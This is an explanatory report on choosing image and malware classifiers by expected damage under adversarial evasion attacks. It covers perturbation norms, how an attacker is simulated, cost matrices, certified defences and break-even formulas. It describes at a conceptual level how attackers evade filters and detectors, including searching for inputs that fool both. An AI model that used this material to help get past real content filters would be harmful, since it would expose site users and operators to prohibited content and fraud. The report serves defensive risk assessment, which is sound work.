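# Choosing classifiers by expected damage under adversarial attack

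## What choosing a classifier by expected damage means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as e-mails into spam and not spam. Organisations usually choose between classifiers by accuracy, the share of test inputs labelled correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide when someone can cause errors on purpose and profit from them. In such cases, an operator can instead choose by expected damage. For each classifier, the operator estimates the probability that an attack will succeed unnoticed, multiplies it by the harm that would follow, and installs the classifier with the lowest product. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (Klemenc and Trittenbach, 2023) presents the method in this form and provides a statistical estimator for the probability.

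Part of the demand for such a number comes from the law. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) names the EU AI Act and emerging security standards as reasons why a company must now state how much risk remains after defending its models.

### An upload filter and its attacker

A website where people post photographs might use a filter to block prohibited ones. The filter is a neural network, a model that has learned from labelled photographs to turn the pixel values of a new one into a score for each class. Someone who wants a blocked picture on the site can alter it a little and try again. If the picture still shows what it showed before and the filter now passes it, the attacker has an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*,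 Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe changes too faint for a viewer to notice that still make a model place an image in an entirely different category with high confidence.

This kind of attack, called evasion, does not change the filter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from, and warns that a defence against one may not help against the other. Choosing a classifier by expected damage addresses only evasion.

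Perturbation size is the distance between the altered picture and the original, and it depends on which norm is used to measure it. Three are common. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ordinary straight-line distance), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose a greyscale picture has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. One attacker shifts every pixel by 2 levels, and another shifts each pixel in a 5 by 5 patch by 40. Both changes have an ℓ2 size of 200. The patch is twenty times larger under ℓ∞ (40 against 2), but the overall shift is four hundred times larger under ℓ0 (10,000 pixels against 25).

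None of the three norms measures what a person would notice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can make its ℓ∞ distance from the original very large, because dark pixels land where bright ones were, though a viewer may hardly care. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a limit on the norm as a model of the threat, not a full theory of what looks similar to people.

How much access attackers have to the filter also strongly affects the expected damage. With full (white-box) access, they have the network's internal parameters and can compute directly which pixel changes will lower the score for "prohibited". Cox and Bunzel describe two methods for attackers with restricted (black-box) access, which they think is closer to real life. Attackers can send the site many variants of a picture and learn from its answers, or they can build a stand-in model, find a picture that fools it,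 and try that picture on the real filter. The second method often works, but its success depends heavily on how similar the stand-in is to the target, so a filter that withstands one such attack may still fail against another, as Uesato and colleagues caution. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, also divides evasion attacks by level of access in its taxonomy.

The filter has a detector behind it, a person or program that may notice an altered input before it does harm. On the website, this could be a moderator who checks new uploads or a second program that looks for statistical traces of tampering. A picture that gets past the filter takes up a few minutes of someone's time if the moderator catches it, and reaches the public if the moderator doesn't.

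### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose the site can choose between two filters, North and South, each right on 96 of every 100 ordinary uploads. (All figures in this example are invented, and the arithmetic comes from no source.) Equally accurate filters can make different mistakes. For example, North might block four holiday pictures, while South might let through four prohibited ones. This example assumes that the two filters make the same mistakes on ordinary uploads.

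Now an attacker alters 1,000 prohibited photographs that both filters block. North lets 600 through, but only after changes of about 16 brightness levels, which leave a visible grain, and the moderator catches nine in ten of those. South lets only 300 through, but after changes of about 2 levels, and the moderator catches only one in ten. Each filter still blocks the rest under every attack the attacker can run.

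| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary uploads | 96% | 96% |
| Altered pictures that fool the filter, of 1,000 | 600 | 300 |
| Altered pictures that also get past the moderator | 60 | 270 |
| Probability of damage per attempt | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Expected damage per attempt, at €200 a picture | €12 | €54 |

The two classifiers are equally accurate, so accuracy gives an operator no reason to prefer either. An operator who chose the one with fewer successful attacks would pick South, and would end up with four and a half times as many prohibited pictures on the site as with the other classifier.

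Costs can reverse the ranking again, this time narrowly in favour of South. If the pictures that get past North are mostly violent ones, at €1,000 each, and those that get past South are mostly copyrighted portraits, at €200 each, the expected damage per attempt is €60 for North and €54 for South.

### Risk as probability times damage

Klemenc and Trittenbach call the quantity to minimise operational risk:

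$$\text{operational risk} = \text{probability of damage} \times \text{size of the damage}$$

The probability of damage is the probability that an attempted attack both fools the model and goes unnoticed. It is the chance that the attack succeeds multiplied by the chance that nobody notices, given that it has succeeded. For North that is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, and for South 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The second chance has to be measured separately for each filter, because what the moderator catches depends on how large a change the attacker must make to get past that filter. If the operator had applied a single site-wide detection rate of, say, 50% to both filters, the products would have been 0.30 for North and 0.15 for South, and South would have wrongly appeared to be the better choice.

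Expected damage is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its cost. If every unnoticed picture costs the same whichever filter let it through, the cost only scales the result, and the operator can rank the filters by probability alone. The number of attempts also scales the result without changing the ranking, as long as both filters attract the same number of attackers. At €200 a picture, ten thousand attempts a year would mean €120,000 of damage with North and €540,000 with South, and a hundred thousand would mean ten times as much for each. The filters may not attract equal numbers of attackers once people learn that one of them is easy to beat.

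The preprint came from neurocat, a Berlin company whose software finds vulnerabilities in machine-learning models, mainly for the car industry, according to its entry in the Adlershof science park's directory (*neurocat GmbH*). An earlier paper by a team from neurocat and Volkswagen, *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues, 2020), also treated risk as an average. It took its definition from statistical decision theory, where risk is the loss averaged over everything that may happen, with each event weighted by its probability. The motivating example is the vision system of a self-driving car in a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that somebody has tampered with a street sign. The team argues that a highly damaging change that almost never occurs calls for less action than a milder one that occurs regularly.

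They also held that errors differ in harm. A pedestrian whom the system overlooks is in more danger on ground that it has marked as drivable than on ground that it has not, and a count of wrongly labelled pixels does not capture this. In their own trial, on twenty networks that classify small photographs, they nevertheless measured only how often the predicted class changed, so the weighting by harm stayed a proposal. Their formula also has no separate term for detection, and this is the part that Klemenc and Trittenbach added. (Comparing classifiers under a simulated attacker is older than either paper and goes back at least to Battista Biggio and colleagues.)

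Risk assessments commonly multiply a probability by a severity. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models, defining the risk of an attack as the probability that it succeeds times the severity of its consequences. This definition has no separate factor for detection either.

Klemenc and Trittenbach's 2023 proposal seems never to have gone beyond a preprint. A German library catalogue lists only the January 2023 version, and searches by title, author and company turn up no journal or conference version and no extension. The proposal has therefore probably not passed peer review. This is more of a concern for the experiment, a single comparison of four public image classifiers, than for the mathematics, which is short and which readers can check.

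### How adversarial risk differs

Machine-learning researchers use a similar name, adversarial risk, for a different quantity. Uesato and colleagues define it as the expected worst-case loss within a fixed distance of each input:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\;\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le \epsilon}\;\ell\big(m_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

For a photograph $x$ with correct label $y$, the formula covers every picture $x'$ whose distance $d$ from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. The filter $m_\theta$, a network with parameters $\theta$, labels each of these pictures, and the loss $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong label. The formula takes the largest penalty for each photograph, then averages over the distribution $D$ of photographs that the filter will receive. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of photographs for which the filter mislabels at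 least one picture within distance $\epsilon$. One minus this share is robust accuracy, which most robustness benchmarks report.

On the example's 1,000 photographs, North has an adversarial risk of 0 and South 0.30 when the limit is 8 brightness levels. When the limit is 20, North's risk rises to 0.60 and South's stays at 0.30, so the ranking reverses. The formula doesn't determine which limit is right. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still describes success under a fixed limit as the common measure of an attack, and curves over a range of limits as the way to avoid depending on a single one. Such curves would show North and South crossing, but the operator would still have to decide which range of limits matters.

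The formula accounts for detection only crudely, through its limit on the size of a change. It counts every change of up to 8 levels in full and ignores larger ones, which amounts to assuming that moderators never notice a change of 8 levels and always notice a change of 9. Real moderators get gradually better at noticing changes as they get larger. If the assumption were true and every error did the same damage, adversarial risk would equal the probability of damage.

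The loss $\ell$ can reflect how much damage each error does. Schwerdtner and colleagues grant that the formula then gives the average of the greatest damage an attacker could do, but they object that a general risk assessment also needs the probability of each change, which a worst case ignores. In routine use, however, the loss is either the training loss or a count of errors, in which a violent picture and a copyrighted portrait have the same weight.

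*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) identifies another fault in the formula, one that directly affects filters. The formula assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of $x$. Suppose the only prohibited thing in a photograph is a small emblem, and the uploader blots it out. Few pixels have changed and the filter now correctly passes the picture, but the formula counts this as an error. The paper's revised definition counts a change as adversarial only if the model classified the original correctly and a reference judge (a human viewer, for pictures) puts the input in the same class before and after. An estimate of damage needs the same restriction, since a picture with nothing prohibited left in it does no harm.

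The cruder measure still has advantages. It requires no data on moderators, whose alertness may change from month to month. An average over likely outcomes may also be the wrong thing to minimise where a single failure would be catastrophic, which is the setting Uesato and colleagues had in mind. With either measure, testers cannot search every picture within the limit, so they run particular attacks, whose success is only a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. Estimates of both the cruder measure and operational risk will therefore be too low if the attacks are weak.

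### The steps of the procedure

1. Put costs on errors. This needs the operator's account of what follows from each kind of mistake. It gives a cost matrix, a table of the harm that results when the model takes an input of one class for another.
2. Simulate the attacker. This needs the candidate models, a sample of correctly labelled inputs, a distance, and an attack set, meaning the attack algorithms that the assumed attacker is able to run. It gives the smallest successful perturbation for each input and model, which is infinite where no attack works.
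3. Estimate detection. This needs altered inputs with changes of many sizes, and the detector's verdict on each. It gives the non-detection function Ψ, the probability that a successful attack of a given perturbation size goes unnoticed.
4. Compute the risk. This needs the cost matrix, the smallest successful perturbations and Ψ. It gives each model's probability of damage and expected damage, with a margin of error.
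5. Choose. This needs the expected damage of every model, under one assumed attacker or under several if the operator does not know whom to expect. It gives the model to install.

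## Putting costs on errors and on attacks

Klemenc and Trittenbach assume that the size of the damage is constant, whichever model the operator installs or if a person does the job instead, so their method ranks models by probability alone. If a few attacks do far more damage than the rest, the method can pick the wrong model.

Suppose attackers get past model 1 unnoticed on 40% of their inputs and past model 2 on 25%. (The figures are invented, and the arithmetic comes from no source.)

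| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed successes that cost 100 | 2% | 10% |
| Unnoticed successes that cost 1 | 38% | 15% |
| Probability of damage | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Expected damage per attack | 2.38 | 10.15 |

The expected damage is 0.02 × 100 + 0.38 × 1 = 2.38 for model 1 and 0.10 × 100 + 0.15 × 1 = 10.15 for model 2. An operator who looked only at probabilities would install model 2, which has more than four times the expected damage. An unnoticed success causes average damage of 5.95 with model 1 and 40.60 with model 2, but the 2023 method treats these averages as equal.

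### Cost matrices under attack

To keep the costs apart, the operator writes them into a cost matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each class that the model may assign. The upload filter of the earlier example might have this one, in euros per picture (again invented):

| True class | Taken for violent | Taken for copyrighted | Taken for permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 0 | 5 | 1,000 |
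| Copyrighted | 5 | 0 | 200 |
| Permitted | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An attacker who wants to get a blocked picture onto the site cares only about the last column. Ordinary errors can fall anywhere in the matrix, and blocking a holiday picture by mistake still annoys a customer. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) makes the same point about malware. Flagging a harmless program has a cost, but an attacker may gain only when malware passes as harmless. An operator may therefore need two matrices, one for ordinary errors and one for attacks.

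Zhang and Evans used such a matrix to score classifiers under attack. Their score relies on a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change up to size $\epsilon$ can turn a given input into a given wrong class. For an input $x_i$ of class $y_i$ and a wrong class $k$, they compute a number $J_\epsilon(x_i; y_i, k)$, a guaranteed lower bound on the lead that the right class keeps over class $k$ under any such change. If the bound is negative, the proof has failed, and the input incurs the cost $C_{y_i k}$:

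$$\text{robust cost}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k}\,C_{y_i k}\;\mathbf{1}\big[J_\epsilon(x_i;\,y_i,k)<0\big]$$

The sum runs over the $n$ test inputs whose class has at least one costly confusion.

Robust cost overstates expected damage in two ways. First, it counts damage wherever a proof fails, even though the bound may be loose and no attack may exist. Second, it adds up the costs of all the unproven classes, although an altered input can be assigned to only one class. If the proof fails for a copyrighted portrait in both wrong columns of the matrix above, the portrait adds €205 to the sum, but a single attempt can do at most €200 of damage. Robust cost also leaves out detection. It can show where a model is weak against costly errors, but an operator should not use it as a forecast of losses in a budget.

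### Training and certifying against the costly errors

A network has limited capacity, and training that protects every class against every other spends some of it on confusions that harm nobody. Zhang and Evans changed the objective of an existing certified training method, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, so that only costly confusions count:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{j}\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k}C_{jk}\,\exp\big(-J_\epsilon(x_i;j,k)\big)\Big)$$

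The first term is the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}$ of the network $f$ on $N$ unaltered inputs. The second adds a penalty for each of the $N_j$ inputs of class $j$, which grows as the guaranteed lead of class $j$ over a costly class shrinks. The penalty weights each confusion by its cost, so a confusion with zero cost adds nothing. The trade-off between accuracy and protection is set by $\alpha$.

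They tested it on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, against changes of up to a fifth of the brightness range per pixel. For the network trained for overall robustness, the proof that a digit could not be misread as a nine failed for 0.26% of ones and 10% of fours. When only misreading fours as nines counted, the new objective cut these failures from 10.08% to 1.02%, and ordinary errors fell slightly, from 3.39% to 3.00%. The gain shrank as more confusions counted. With all confusions of even digits in the cost matrix, failures fell only from 13.13% to 9.44%.

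One of Zhang and Evans's cost matrices represents a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. Only changes to a larger digit have a cost, equal to the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 9 costs 64 and turning a 1 into a 2 costs 1. Robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947, and ordinary errors barely changed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a matrix that put ten times the cost on mistaking a vehicle for an animal reduced robust cost by less, from 4.183 to 3.095. These results date from 2018 and come from small networks, and Zhang and Evans call the models toys.

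Randomized smoothing extends certificates to larger networks. The classifier labels many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most frequent label. A small change to the input can shift the vote only a little, so a clear majority guarantees the answer within a certain distance. If $p_1$ is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, $p_2$ the share of the runner-up and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, the guaranteed ℓ2 distance is

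$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the runner-up with the most frequent label among the costly ones. Suppose the filter labels 70% of the noisy copies of a violent picture "violent", 25% "copyrighted" and 5% "permitted", with $\sigma$ = 0.5. The ordinary guarantee reaches 0.25 × (0.524 + 0.674) = 0.30. If only "permitted" counts as costly, the guarantee reaches 0.25 × (0.524 + 1.645) = 0.54 (arithmetic from no source). The network is the same in both cases, but the second question is narrower and easier to answer.

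The shares have to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so Xin and colleagues use a lower confidence bound for the winner and an upper one for the costly label. They also trained networks to widen the guarantee for costly confusions. On CIFAR-10, with one class marked as costly to get wrong, they could guarantee 54.8% of that class's test pictures against changes of ℓ2 size 0.5 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1). The best training method that ignored costs reached 27.3%. An older method reached 53.5% when they added extra weight for the costly class, so most of the improvement seems to come from using costs at all, and little from their particular objective.

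The same team tested classifiers on photographs of skin lesions, with a missed malignant lesion weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The certified share rose to 34.4%, from 21.1% for the best result without this weighting. Even with no attacker involved, the classifier caught only 41.3% of malignant lesions (its recall), which is a reason to count ordinary errors alongside attacks.

### Classifiers that weigh costs only on ordinary inputs

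Cost-sensitive classification is much older than these methods, and an operator may already have a classifier that takes costs into account, usually on unaltered data. One common version leaves the network unchanged but picks the class with the lowest expected cost, given the network's probabilities, instead of the most probable class. If missing a violent picture costs €1,000 and wrongly blocking a harmless one costs €10, the filter should block a picture whenever the probability of "violent" exceeds 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1%.

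Lowering the threshold from the usual 50% to 1% makes an attack harder. To get a picture that the network rates 99% violent past the 50% threshold, an attacker has to lower its log-odds from 4.6 to 0. To get it past the 1% threshold, they have to lower them to −4.6, which is twice as far. But the lower threshold doesn't make the network's probabilities any steadier. Faint changes can make an unprotected network highly confident in a wrong class, as Uesato and colleagues described, and such a change may cross either threshold.

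Zhang and Evans compared four networks on a version of the cheque-forging task in which changing a digit into a smaller one also had a small cost. Training on unaltered digits had made one of the networks cost-sensitive.

| Network | Ordinary errors | Average cost of ordinary errors | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Cost-sensitive on unaltered data | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
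| Trained for overall robustness | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Trained for cost-sensitive robustness | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Cost-sensitive training on unaltered digits cut the cost of ordinary errors by 70% but left robust cost unchanged at 85.197. That is the highest value the cost matrix allows on this test set (this report's own calculation), so the certificate failed for every costly confusion of every digit. An attacker may not be able to produce all of these confusions, because such certificates are very loose on networks not trained for them.

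Attacks that researchers actually ran give a more favourable picture. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) tested a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and that others had already trained to resist attacks. The researchers chose 100 classes at random to treat as sensitive. They assigned a cost of 200 to mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one, and between 1 and 5 to other errors. Then they attacked the network in several ways. One attack pushed each picture towards a random wrong class. Another, which they designed, raised the expected cost of even the lowest-cost decision, driving the network towards a point where every decision looks equally bad.

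| | Most probable class: accuracy | Cost | Cheapest class: accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Attack towards random classes | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Attack on expected cost | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

Against the classifier that picks the most probable class, the attack on cost caused fewer errors than the random attack but 65% more damage. An operator who tested models by counting successful attacks would have called it the weaker attack. The classifier that weighs costs in its decisions did less damage under attack than the first classifier did without one, though the attack still raised its average cost by 47%. When the attacker first calibrated the network, adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right, the cost rose to 4.16. It fell to 3.39 when the defender calibrated as well.

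These attacks ran for only ten steps, and Hartnett and colleagues found that many did considerably more harm with one or two hundred. The attacks also relied on knowing the defender's cost matrix, which a real attacker may have to guess. On an upload site, though, an attacker could easily guess that letting a violent picture through is worse for the defender than blocking a holiday one.

### Where the cost figures come from

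Hartnett and colleagues chose their costs more or less arbitrarily. They ask whether a missed malignant tumour is ten, a hundred or a thousand times worse than a false alarm, and leave the answer to be decided for each application. Many operators will have no better basis for choosing their own costs.

Rough ratings are one way around this. *Mitigating Risk in Neural Network Classifiers* (Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson, 2022) follows an international risk-management standard and uses a five-point scale from very low to very high. An expert rates how often each class will turn up and how bad each confusion would be. Tests on the network provide a rating for how often it makes each confusion, and two lookup tables combine the three ratings into a risk level. For example, if a class has medium frequency, the network confuses it very often, and the impact is high, the risk is high. On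 CIFAR-10, nine pairs of classes exceeded the level the team had decided to tolerate.

The procedure does not account for attackers, so an operator who applies it to attacks should rate how often attackers will submit each class, which may have little to do with how often that class appears in ordinary traffic. The ratings also can't be added up, so they can't be used to calculate expected damage, but they are useful for finding the few confusions whose cost is worth estimating in euros.

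The figure often doesn't need to be exact. In the example at the start of this section, let a serious error do $k$ times as much damage as a minor one. The expected damage is then 0.02$k$ + 0.38 for model 1 and 0.10$k$ + 0.15 for model 2, and the two are equal at $k$ = 2.9. The operator only needs to decide whether a serious error is more than about three times as bad as a minor one. The choice of model is the same whether it is ten or a thousand times as bad.

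### Adding ordinary errors and the attack share

So far the comparison has concerned attacks alone. Most inputs to most classifiers are not attacks, and a model that resists attacks often makes more ordinary errors. Expected damage per input has to include both:

$$R=(1-\pi)\,c_e\,e+\pi\,c_a\,p$$

- $R$ is the expected damage per input.
- $\pi$ is the attack share, the fraction of inputs in use that an attacker has altered.
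- $e$ is the model's error rate on unaltered inputs, and $c_e$ the average cost of such an error.
- $p$ is the probability of damage, which the operator estimates from simulated attacks and data on detection.
- $c_a$ is the average cost of an attack that succeeds unnoticed.

Now compare an accurate model $A$ with a robust model $R$, which has more ordinary errors ($e_R > e_A$) but a lower probability of damage ($p_R < p_A$). The two are equally good when

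$$(1-\pi)\,c_e\,e_A+\pi\,c_a\,p_A=(1-\pi)\,c_e\,e_R+\pi\,c_a\,p_R$$

Collecting the attack terms on one side and the ordinary errors on the other gives

$$\pi\,c_a\,(p_A-p_R)=(1-\pi)\,c_e\,(e_R-e_A)$$

and dividing gives the break-even odds of an attack:

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{c_e\,(e_R-e_A)}{c_a\,(p_A-p_R)}$$

Above these odds the robust model does less damage, and below them the accurate one does. Suppose $A$ gets 5% of ordinary inputs wrong and $R$ gets 11% wrong, with damage probabilities of 0.80 and 0.30. At equal costs the odds are 0.06/0.50 = 0.12, and the break-even share is 0.12/1.12, or 10.7%. If an unnoticed attack costs 50 times as much as an ordinary error, the odds fall to 0.0024. (The numbers are invented, and this arithmetic comes from no source.)

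| Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 0.012% |

If a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal damage, about one input in nine has to be an attack before the robust model is worth its extra errors. If a successful attack does 50 times as much damage, the threshold falls to one input in 418.

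The formula uses the same $c_e$ and $c_a$ for both models, so it again assumes constant damage. If the models fail in different ways, the operator should use the cost matrices to compute each model's average damage per ordinary input and per attack. The break-even odds are then the robust model's extra damage per ordinary input divided by the damage it prevents per attack.

A robust model may also cost more to build. If the extra expense comes to $d$ per input, the break-even share becomes

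$$\pi=\frac{c_e\,(e_R-e_A)+d}{c_a\,(p_A-p_R)+c_e\,(e_R-e_A)}$$

If an error costs €1, an attack costs €50, and €50,000 of extra training is spread over a million inputs, the extra training cost per input, $d$, is €0.05. This raises the break-even share from 0.24% to 0.44%. Over a hundred million inputs, the same expense barely changes the break-even share.

### The case against buying robustness

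Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025; preprint 2023) that most real-world applications don't immediately need robust models. They object that robust training can take a hundred to over a thousand times as much computation, that it usually makes models less accurate, and that attacks on the average company are rare or easier to stop by other means.

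Their break-even model is the formula above with two assumptions that favour the robust model. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds ($p_A$ = 1), and attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as it makes ordinary errors ($p_R = e_R$). If an error and a successful attack cost the same, the robust model has the lower expected cost when it loses less accuracy than the attack share times the ordinary model's accuracy. With an ordinary model that is 95% accurate and an attack share of 1%, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Two of the paper's printed equations contain mistakes, a missing factor and a wrong sign, but the rule is correct.

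The example depends heavily on equal costs. If the 95% and the 1% stay the same but an attack costs 50 times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model breaks even at an accuracy of 63%. With the less generous damage probabilities of 0.80 and 0.30, it can lose 25 points of accuracy and still break even. This arithmetic, too, does not come from a source. Raff and colleagues concede that equal costs are unrealistic. When a lender approves a bad loan by mistake, the borrower may repay or a court may force repayment, whereas a fraudster will already have moved the money abroad. They accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude and that a robust model may then be worth building.

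Their general recommendation must therefore depend on the attack share. They put this share near zero for attackers with full knowledge of the model, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm, such as altering a patient's record instead of the scan. They rate it medium or low for evasion with partial or minimal access, and call that threat realistic. They also cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. Lower success rates also weaken the case for robustness. If limited access cut both damage probabilities in the example to a third, the break-even share at 50 to 1 would rise from 0.24% to about 0.7%.

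Raff and colleagues based these ratings on the scenario and their own judgment, not on measurements. Their eight case studies, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, suggest that safeguards outside the model would often have been enough. In one case, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues say the office should have used fingerprints or issued cryptographic keys. Public cases are weak evidence of how common attacks are, though, because evasions that nobody notices are never catalogued.

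The paper's exceptions include banks and governments, which face attackers with a lot to gain or a lot of resources, and companies that expose their customers as well as themselves by putting their models into other firms' products. A model that runs on the customer's machine is also open to inspection. Researchers took apart the antivirus product Cylance, found text that it treated as a sign of harmless files, and added this text to malicious files, which the product then let through. Raff and colleagues say robust methods are one of the only workable remedies in this case.

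For everyone else, they propose cheaper measures that correspond to terms in the formula. Requiring a credit card at sign-up lowers $\pi$ by discouraging attackers. Frequent retraining lowers $p$ by making prepared attacks outdated. Carefully relabelling a random sample of inputs gives an upper bound on $\pi$, which the whole argument depends on.

The sample size the operator needs depends on the costs. If the auditors recognise every altered input and find none, 27 inputs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the attack share is below 10.7%, the break-even point at equal costs. To conclude that it is below 0.24%, they need about 1,250 (this report's own arithmetic). The result holds only for the period the sample covers, because attackers who ignored a filter last year may start targeting it once somebody publishes a way past it.

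## Simulating the attacker

Once the costs are settled, the operator runs attacks on each candidate model to find out how often attackers would get past it and how large a change to the input they would need. The results depend on which attacker the operator assumes.

### Turning an assumed attacker into a test

Attackers start from inputs that they stand to gain by altering. In Klemenc and Trittenbach's example, someone wants to post a copyright-protected picture, so the operator should sample copyright-protected pictures that the filter blocks. A sample of ordinary uploads would mislead. Suppose 95% of uploads are harmless, attacks can get 90% of the harmless ones blocked, and they can get only 20% of the prohibited ones through. Attacks would then fool the filter on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 86.5% of ordinary uploads, but the figure that matters to the site is 20%. (These figures are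 invented, and the arithmetic comes from no source.)

The operator also has to define a successful attack. Klemenc and Trittenbach's algorithm counts an attack as successful if it changes the model's prediction, but their experiment counts it if the prediction disagrees with the correct label. The two definitions differ for inputs that the model already gets wrong. Suppose the filter passes 4 of 100 prohibited pictures before anyone alters them. The first definition counts those four as successes only if an attack makes the filter block them, which would help the site. The second counts them as successes that need no alteration. A damage estimate should leave them out and treat them as ordinary errors, since nobody needs an attack to exploit them.

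With more than two classes, an attack should count as successful only if the resulting misclassification does real damage according to the cost matrix. An attack that makes the filter classify a violent picture as copyrighted changes the prediction, but the picture stays blocked.

The attacker's access to the model then determines which attacks belong in the attack set.

| What the attacker can do | Attacks that belong in the set |
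|---|---|
| Read the model's parameters | Attacks that calculate from the parameters how to change each pixel, and all the attacks below |
| Submit inputs and see the answers | Attacks that search by trial and error, and attacks made on a substitute model |
| Submit inputs without seeing any answers first | Attacks made on a substitute model |

Computing power further limits which attacks an attacker can use, because some require running the model thousands of times for a single picture. Klemenc and Trittenbach acknowledge that attackers may be able to run only some of the attacks open to them, but leave aside how to choose those attacks well.

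### Why random noise understates the attacker

Attackers choose which way to change each pixel, so they can move a filter's score much further than random noise of the same size. Adding random noise to each picture and counting the filter's failures would be much easier than simulating an attacker, but it would miss this difference. The simplest filter multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If all the weights have the same magnitude $w$, an attacker who knows their signs can shift every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction and move the score by $nw\epsilon$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only $\sqrt{n}\,w\epsilon$.

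For a classifier that computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, random noise must be about $\sqrt{n}$ times larger than an attacker's change to have the same effect. In a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, the ratio is 100, so if the attacker needs to shift each pixel by 2 brightness levels, random noise would need shifts of about 200, which would ruin the picture. (This calculation is not taken from a source.) Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but random noise is a poor substitute for a search there too. Klemenc and Trittenbach make this objection to earlier estimates of error probability, which were based on changes drawn uniformly at random and so did not account for an attacker who searches efficiently.

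### Running the attacks and keeping the smallest success

The simulation has five steps:

1. Take an input from the attacker's sample that the model classifies correctly.
2. Run every attack in the set on it.
3. Discard the results that don't count as successes.
4. Measure how far each remaining result lies from the original, and keep the nearest. If nothing remains, record infinity.
5. Repeat for every input and every candidate model.

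For an input $x$, a model $M$ and an attack set $\mathcal{A}$, this gives the smallest successful perturbation:

$$d_{\mathcal{A}}(x,M)=\min\{\,d(x',x)\;:\;x'=a(x,M),\;a\in\mathcal{A},\;x'\text{ succeeds}\,\}$$

Here are invented results for four pictures and three attacks, in brightness levels:

| Picture | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | fails | 3 |
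| 2 | 9 | fails | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | fails | fails | fails | ∞ |

Attack 1 succeeds as often as the whole set, but on its own it would give 6 and 9 for the first two pictures instead of 3 and 5. The operator would then overestimate how many altered pictures a moderator would catch.

Many attacks search for any change within a fixed size limit that fools the classifier, even if a smaller one would work. Klemenc and Trittenbach ran three attacks from Foolbox, an open-source library, with eight limits each, and counted these as 24 attacks. Minimum-norm attacks search directly for the smallest change that works. Some of them tighten the limit after each success and loosen it after each failure.

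In Klemenc and Trittenbach's model, attackers can see whether the filter passes a picture, but they can't ask the moderator in advance whether it looks suspicious. They therefore assume that smaller changes are less likely to be noticed, and choose the smallest change that gets past the filter.

If attackers can test their pictures against the detector, they have no reason to care about size and can search for a picture that gets past both the classifier and the detector. Uesato and colleagues tried this in 2018 with a detector that flagged statistically unlikely images. It caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made without regard to it, but none of those made to evade it as well. When attackers can run such a search, the operator's simulation should count an attack as successful only if it also evades the detector. A detection program that returns results immediately is much more vulnerable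 to this search than a moderator who looks at pictures days later.

The assumption also fails if the distance doesn't match what the detector notices. A slight rotation is large under ℓ∞, so the simulation would reject it and choose a faint grain that a moderator might find more suspicious. Klemenc and Trittenbach use the common norms but acknowledge that researchers still disagree about which distances match human perception.

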